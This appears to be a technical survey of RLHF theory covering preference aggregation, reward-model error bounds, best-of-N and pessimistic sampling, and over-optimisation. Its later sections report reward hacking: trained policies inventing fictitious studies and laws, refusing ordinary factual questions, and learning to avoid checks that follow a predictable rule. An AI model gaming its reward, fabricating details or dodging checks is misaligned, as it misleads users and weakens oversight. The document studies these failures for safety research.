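Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b beats c slightly more often (0.025% of the time against 0.022%) because a few people love it. If c appears in the data 100,000 times as often as a or b, nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from their comparisons with c, so the fitted reward ranks b above a. Suppose the reference policy gives a and b about half the time each and c almost never. A KL limit of log 2 then lets the policy move freely between a and b but not to c. RLHF therefore gives b almost every time, which yields about 1/500 of the utility of a. Nash learning instead uses the direct comparison between a and b, which a wins 73% of the time.

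This example requires comparison data very unlike the reference policy's output. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) shows that this mismatch, rather than RLHF itself, causes the exponential loss. The paper analyses RLHF with fitted rewards capped at R_max. In a representative regime, distortion is of order R_max · B, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and under the reference policy. If the comparisons come from the reference policy itself, distortion is of order R_max, which is the best possible up to a constant. Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the second reads as a correction to the more pessimistic interpretation of the first. Developers who reuse comparisons of other models' responses may still face the higher distortion.

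Gölz and colleagues treat each prompt separately and give each response its own reward. A reward model that scores all responses with shared parameters can fail in a more basic way. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that, with linear rewards, the fitted model can rank one response above another even if every annotator prefers the other. The model has limited flexibility, so the fit is determined mainly by the comparisons that affect the likelihood most, and the unanimous pair may not be among them.

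### Knowing which answers come from the same person

Anonymous labels can't be used to tell whether users are nearly indifferent or disagree with each other. If each user answered the question about the table twice, with independent errors, 87% would give the same answer both times. In the population where everyone finds the table 0.12 better, only about 50% would. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much the reward gap varies between people, then correct the DPO likelihood for that variation. The method needs only two labels per person, but the correction is approximate, so it may not find the best policy even with unlimited data.

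If every type of user labels every pair of responses, a learner can obtain a consistent estimate, one that converges to the policy with the highest average reward. The learner keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose reward for the first response exceeds their reward for the second by a gap g is e^g times as likely to choose the first. These factors multiply when all types agree, so the odds that they all chose the first response rather than the second are e raised to the sum of their gaps. Dividing that sum by the number of types gives the average gap, which the learner needs.

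The method discards most of its labels because it uses only the answers on which all types agree. The table example has five equally common types of user, three who prefer the table by a gap of 2 and two who prefer the text by a gap of 5. All five agree about once in 590 tries, so each usable answer takes about 2,900 labels, and estimating the average gap to within a standard error of 0.1 takes roughly 670,000. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss that trains the policy directly on such data must discard the disagreements.

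A developer who knows each annotator's type can instead fit a separate reward model for each type and average their scores. This uses every label, and about 4,600 labels would give the same precision here if the developer divided them well between the groups. However, the developer must train and store several models.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The trained policy's ranking agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. They built the training data by redrawing the three types' answers until all three agreed, so the comparison does not count the discarded labels.

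Assumptions about how people differ can replace some of this information. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that each person's utility is linear in known features, with different weights for different people. One comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility, and two are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. With Bradley–Terry answers, one can suffice because if two responses differ very little, everyone's utility gap between them is small. The logistic curve is almost straight over that range, so the pooled win rate gives the average gap.

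This can still take many labels. If every gap in the table example is 100 times smaller, the response with more of the table's features wins 49.8% of the time. That is on the correct side of 50%, but it takes about 62,500 labels to reduce the standard error to 0.2 percentage points, the distance from 50%.

### What should the policy aim for?

More information does not settle whose preferences should count when people disagree. In the table example, three common targets lead to three different policies:

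| Target | Policy | Sighted readers (60%) get | Screen-reader users (40%) get | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | Always text | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Majority preference | Always table | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Worst-off group | Table 71%, text 29% | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The case for average utility is that it takes the strength of preferences into account and counts everyone equally. Shirali and colleagues add that the absolute level of a person's reward cannot be learned from comparisons, so the target should not depend on it. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards have this property, and unequal weights would need a special justification.

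A weighted sum depends on the scale of each person's reward, and in the Bradley–Terry model that scale reflects how consistently the person answers. Someone who is decisive by temperament therefore gets more weight than someone who cares just as much but hesitates. The average also doesn't reflect how utility is distributed among people. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, so both average 2.

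Majority preference doesn't require people's utilities to share a zero or a scale, and it remains well defined when preferences are cyclic. Anonymous comparisons are enough to learn it. Nash learning also has the best possible distortion, so a developer who cares about average utility but has only anonymous labels has a good reason to use it. But Nash learning ignores how strongly people feel. If 51% of users disagree with the other 49% about every prompt and nobody makes mistakes, it always chooses the majority's favourite response over the minority's.

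A policy that maximizes the reward of the worst-off group prevents that outcome. In this example, its average reward is also higher than that of the majority's choice. But choosing this policy requires knowing absolute reward levels, which cannot be learned from comparisons. If both formats were worth 6 more to sighted readers, every comparison would come out as before, but screen-reader users would always be worse off, and the policy should switch to plain text for everyone. The developer also has to decide which groups count, and a tiny group can then determine what everybody receives.

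If the developer knows which groups a user belongs to, the policy can give different users different responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs only one comparison per person and allows groups to overlap, such as students and screen-reader users. As the data grow, the upper bound on its distortion within every group approaches D, measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

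The bound on the number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. With 4 responses, 10 groups, a smallest group of 5% and no effective KL limit, the bound is about 4.7 million comparisons for one prompt. That many comparisons ensure, with 95% confidence, that no fixed policy beats the learned one by more than 55% to 45% within any group. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

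Giving different answers to people with different preferences works well when they disagree about coffee or the format of a table. It does not resolve disagreements about what the system should refuse to do or state as fact. For those, Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy for everyone may be preferable.

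## When a learned reward model can be trusted

Even when people's preferences fit a single reward, a developer has only an estimate of it. Let r⋆ be the true reward and r̂ the reward model, and suppose that r̂ has a small, known average error on responses like those in its training data. Training the policy against r̂ pushes it towards the responses that r̂ scores highest, which may be very different from those in r̂'s training data.

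### From average error to lost reward

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses:

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Score from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.99% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Flawed | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is wrong only about the flawed response, which it rates as excellent although it is worthless. Over responses from the reference policy, its root-mean-square error is √(0.0001 × 1²) = 0.01, and it ranks 99.9% of pairs of different responses correctly. But the policy with the highest expected score always gives the flawed response and loses 0.9. If the reference policy gave that response once in a million draws, the error would fall to 0.001 and the loss would still be 0.9. So for any nonzero average error, however small, there is a distribution of responses for which a policy can look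 optimal and be almost as bad as possible.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a large error can also be harmless if it adds the same amount to every score.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that connects the two quantities. Let ρ be the root-mean-square error on the training distribution μ, and let

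C(π) = E_π[π(y | x)/μ(y | x)],

which is large if the policy π often gives responses that are rare in the training data. The average error on π's own responses is then at most √C(π) · ρ. For the policy that always gives the flawed response, C is 10,000 and the bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is exactly how much the score overstates that response.

A bound on regret follows. The policy π̂ with the highest expected score can beat the best policy π⋆ only if r̂ overrates π̂, underrates π⋆, or both. Its regret is therefore at most

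(√C(π⋆) + √C(π̂)) · ρ.

If every response has probability at least p in the training data, C is at most 1/p and the regret is at most 2ρ/√p, so a low enough error ρ guarantees low regret. In the example, p is 1/10,000, and an error of 0.0005 would guarantee a regret of at most 0.1. But a long text can easily have a probability of e^(−1000) under a language model, and the same guarantee would then require an error below e^(−500).

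### A limit for every selection method

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how well any method can do with a fixed reward model. The developer can draw any number of responses from the reference policy and see each one's score and probability, but must return only one. Huang and colleagues prove that for every method, and for every C from 16 up to the largest possible value, there is a problem on which some policy with coverage coefficient at most C does better than the method by at least √C · ρ/4.

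To see why, suppose the reference policy produces 10,000 responses with equal probability and the reward model scores them all 0.5. One response has a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0.5. The root-mean-square error ρ is only 0.005, but the best response can't be identified from the scores or probabilities. Any method will miss it 9,999 times out of 10,000 and lose 0.5, which is √C · ρ with C = 10,000. More computation does not help, because the developer lacks information about the true reward.

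Refitting a misspecified reward model to more data doesn't remove the misspecification. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learner, there is a true reward for which regret is at least on the order of √(Cε₀) plus a term that shrinks with more data. Here ε₀ is the approximation error of the reward class.

### Why best-of-N gets worse

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model. It draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. In the example with three responses, it gives these averages:

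| N | 1 | 10 | 58 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| True reward | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

At first, a larger N makes the draws more likely to include the good response. Past N = 58, it mainly makes them more likely to include the flawed one. The score keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

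Huang and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-N against a policy with coverage coefficient C by a quantity of order

R_max · C · log(R_max/ρ)/N + √N · ρ.

The first term accounts for the risk that the draws include nothing as good as the other policy's responses, and the second accounts for the reward model's errors. Best-of-N returns any given response at most N times as often as the reference does, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N. The two terms balance when N is about (R_max · C · log(R_max/ρ)/ρ)^(2/3). In the example, ignoring constants, this gives about 280 draws and a true reward of 0.88.

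Even with the best N, best-of-N can be far from optimal on harder problems. Huang and colleagues prove that for every N, there are problems on which best-of-N loses reward on the order of ρ^(2/3), even though C is bounded and the general limit is of order ρ. When ρ is 0.01, ρ^(2/3) is about 0.046. Best-of-N does nearly as well as any method if the policy it is compared with never raises any response's probability by more than a modest factor. But the developer still has to choose N without knowing the value at which the true reward starts to fall, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

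A softer version of best-of-N picks one of the N responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked, instead of always picking the highest-scoring one. In an experiment in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), this reduced over-optimisation when the reward model was weak.

### A pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, penalises the quantity that magnifies errors. It maximises expected score minus β times the χ² divergence from the reference, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2. The solution is

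π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max{0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β},

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. A response that scores below λ gets probability zero. Above λ, the multiplier grows in proportion to the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The method samples from this policy without training a new model:

1. Draw N responses from the reference and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the multiplier averages 1 over these responses.
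3. Go through a set of N draws from the reference and accept each with a probability proportional to its multiplier.
4. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return one more draw from the reference.

The difference from a KL penalty is large in the three-response example. The table gives the true reward of the exact optimum under each penalty:

| β | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
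| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

With a well-chosen β, the KL penalty does almost as well as the χ² penalty. But halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 ruins the KL policy, while the χ² policy performs well over a wide range of β.

The guarantee is that, once N is large enough, regret against a policy with coverage coefficient C is at most of order

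√C · ρ + βC + ρ²/β.

Setting β = ρ/√C makes all three terms equal to √C · ρ, which matches the general lower bound up to a constant. For a fixed β, this bound on regret also holds for every larger N. In the example, the recommended β is about 0.003 and requires about 3,300 draws, ignoring constants. At that β, the exact χ² policy earns 0.90, while best-of-N with 3,300 draws earns 0.65. The developer still has to choose β without knowing C, and perhaps without knowing ρ.

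Huang and colleagues tested the method on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, a general knowledge test. They used four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 responses per question:

| Task and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
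|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

Pessimism did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error, which is about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the other tasks. The clearest gain came on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N did worse than the base model. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept N fixed at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect that the gaps are small because every answer in these tasks is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N does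 well in that case.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

In the three-response example, scores can't exceed 1. In practice, reward model scores often have no upper limit, so the tail of their distribution matters. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected scores and KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

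The proof raises the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the expected score, because those responses score at least t. Suppose a score exceeds t with probability e^(−√t) under the reference, and take c = 10:

| Threshold t | Probability under the reference | New probability | Gain in expected score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | e^(−10) | 10% | about 12 | 0.67 |
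| 10,000 | e^(−100) | 0.1% | about 10 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | e^(−1000) | 0.001% | about 10 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference 99.999% of the time. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, its true reward can differ from the reference's by at most about 0.00001. A penalty of β times 0.01 hardly offsets a gain of 10, and a larger c can make the gain arbitrarily large. If scores are instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, any policy that raises the expected score by 10 has a KL divergence of at least 50.

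Kwa and colleagues also give a condition under which the penalty works. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls. The last step of the published proof assumes this result, but a short argument proves it for tails lighter than any exponential. The score is the true reward V plus the error X, so the tilt factor exp((V + X)/β) splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the policy favours high true reward as strongly as it would without the error.

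Light tails are not enough without independence. In one of their examples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The score is exact for responses whose true reward is below −1 or above 1, and has a normal error with variance 4 for those in between. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. Even so, almost all the very highest scores belong to responses in the middle range that had a large positive error. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore can't raise the average true reward past about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but high scores favour the upper end of the middle range, which makes it 1.)

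To measure the tails of reward model scores, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B to score 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but raise the average score by less than 0.03. They conclude that these reward models are probably light-tailed. Over-optimisation still happens, and they think the likely cause is that the models' errors depend on the true quality of the response.

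### Replacing KL with Rényi divergence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = log E_ref[(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))^α]/(α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, but a larger α penalises large increases in probability more heavily. For the policy in the last row of the table above, the KL divergence is 0.01 and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 977.

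With a limit on the Rényi divergence, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by a power of the amount by which the score exceeds a threshold. For α = 2, this has the same form as Huang and colleagues' pessimistic policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected score stays bounded under this limit if the probability of a score above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, for some θ > 0. This includes the example with e^(−√t).

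Their theorem limits how much the score can rise but does not bound the loss of true reward. It is also loose, since it allows a considerable gain even when the policy equals the reference and the gain must be zero. For α = 2, Tang and colleagues' bound gives a guarantee about true reward. If the reward model's training responses came from the reference policy, the Rényi divergence for each prompt is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. A limit of 4 on this divergence therefore means that the average score overstates the true reward by at most e² · ρ, or about 0.07 for ρ = 0.01.

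Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the scores of a small reward model and measured quality with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which preserves the ranking. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. They found a similar pattern when they trained a model to find token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores too highly. But they used the same penalty coefficient, β = 1, throughout, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL. Some of the stability may therefore come from a stronger penalty and not from its different shape.

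### When the prompts change as well

The prompts in the training data can also differ from those in deployment. Tang and colleagues show that √C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. If medical questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 10% of the prompts in use, the prompt factor is about 1.35. If they instead make up only 0.01% of the labelled prompts, it is about 10, even when the policy hasn't changed. A KL penalty doesn't reduce this factor, because it compares responses to the same prompt.

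Tang and colleagues' bound also covers the effect of clipping on the KL penalty. Developers estimate the penalty from the log ratio log(π/π_ref) of sampled responses, and often clip extreme values to keep training stable. Suppose a policy always gives a response that the reference gives once in e^20 draws. The log ratio is 20, so with β = 0.05 the penalty should be 1, but clipping at 5 reduces it to 0.25. Sampling more responses doesn't correct this error. Tang and colleagues recommend clipping a smaller share of the responses as the number of sampled prompts and responses grows.

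### Over-optimisation in recent experiments

Experiments on over-optimisation usually use a strong "gold" reward model in place of human raters. Researchers train a weaker proxy on the gold model's preferences, optimise a policy against the proxy, and use the gold model to score the resulting policy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move from the reference, given the number of comparisons behind the proxy. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

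s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy can gain only by choosing among responses that appear in the comparisons, and there are at most 2M of these. Even with p = 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit only from 4.7s to 5.2s. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow like log(pM).

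The assumption of independent rewards is extreme, because it means that comparisons give no information about unlabelled responses. With a linear reward, by contrast, a few thousand comparisons can be enough to score every possible text. The formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

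In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies against proxies from both families for 600 steps with a KL penalty. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score mostly levelled off instead of collapsing. In one run, the unmatched share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

The Qwen and Llama proxies both ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly, but policies trained against them failed in opposite ways. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details, such as fictitious studies and laws, in answer to 97% to 100% of questions about things that don't exist. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did so for 17% to 30% of these questions, but left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Neither proxy could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones;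 the Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident details, and the Llama proxy to advice on how to look something up.

In other settings, true performance does fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on scores from written checklists and tested them on different tasks. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

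*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a model trained for legal reasoning became less accurate early in training. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy score rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. This resembles the result of Kwa and colleagues but may not be an example of it, because training software often logs KL as an average per token. If that happened here, the divergence for a whole response would be far larger.

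### What a developer can check

Held-out accuracy is the easiest check, but it barely measures errors on rare responses. In the three-response example, a test set of 1,000 pairs from the reference policy would contain no flawed response 82% of the time. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of errors, and the two proxies fail differently even though both are 79.8% accurate. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before they score do better on validation tasks, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them. The bounds above use ρ, which developers typically can't observe from comparisons alone, as Tang and colleagues note.

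Coverage is easy to bound for best-of-N. The coverage coefficient is at most N²/(2N − 1), by a formula that Zhang and colleagues use, which gives 8.3 for N = 16. The score then overstates the true reward by at most 2.9ρ on average. For a trained policy, a developer can estimate the coefficient by averaging π/π_ref over the policy's own responses, but a few very large ratios may dominate the average. In the training run that Ye and colleagues cite, the average ratio was above e^25. Even with ρ = 0.01, the bound on the error is then about 2,700, which is too large to be useful for a reward between 0 and 1.

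Tails are hard to check by sampling, because 16,000 responses reveal little about events much rarer than one in 16,000. Deliberately searching for nonsensical responses with high scores can find errors that ordinary samples miss, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist. Capping the scores prevents unlimited inflation, but the flawed response in the example caused harm with a score of only 1.

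The most direct check is to collect fresh labels on the optimised policy's responses. If people compare about 385 of them with responses from the reference policy, the developer knows the win rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, however bad the reward model is. In the example, the policy that maximises the score gives the flawed response every time, so the problem would be obvious. A fault that affects one response in 1,000 would have only a 32% chance of appearing among the 385. If the labellers have a common bias, the fresh labels will also contain it.

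Fresh labels can also correct the reward model, but how well they do so depends on which responses people label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret by the remaining error on the labelled responses times a coverage factor. This factor is small only if the labelled responses cover a range of policies between the one that is best for the corrected reward model and the one that is best for the true reward. Labels on the current policy's responses show which of them the reward model overrates, but show little about good responses that it underrates, because the policy rarely produces those. The survey also reports that repeated retraining on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but helps less each time.

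Wang and colleagues tested checking some responses during training. For each checked response, they replaced the proxy score with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by more than a set tolerance. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of responses instead of 2% raised the policy's win rate by about four percentage points. Rare checks with heavy penalties did little better than no checks. Checking responses at random was as efficient per check as targeting suspicious ones. With targeted checks, slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold that triggers a check, an early sign that policies can learn to avoid checks that follow a predictable rule.

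A broader test needs criteria that played no part in training. In *Alignment via Generalization* by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), a developer describes the intended behaviour through many specific requirements, each with its own test cases, loss and acceptable level of loss. Once the model is final, the developer draws new requirements at random and compares how much the model violates them with how much it violates the training requirements. To estimate the difference in average squared violation to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, the paper's simplest method needs about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 test cases. These numbers don't depend on the model's size or how the developer trained it, but the new requirements must be a random sample of everything the developer cares about.
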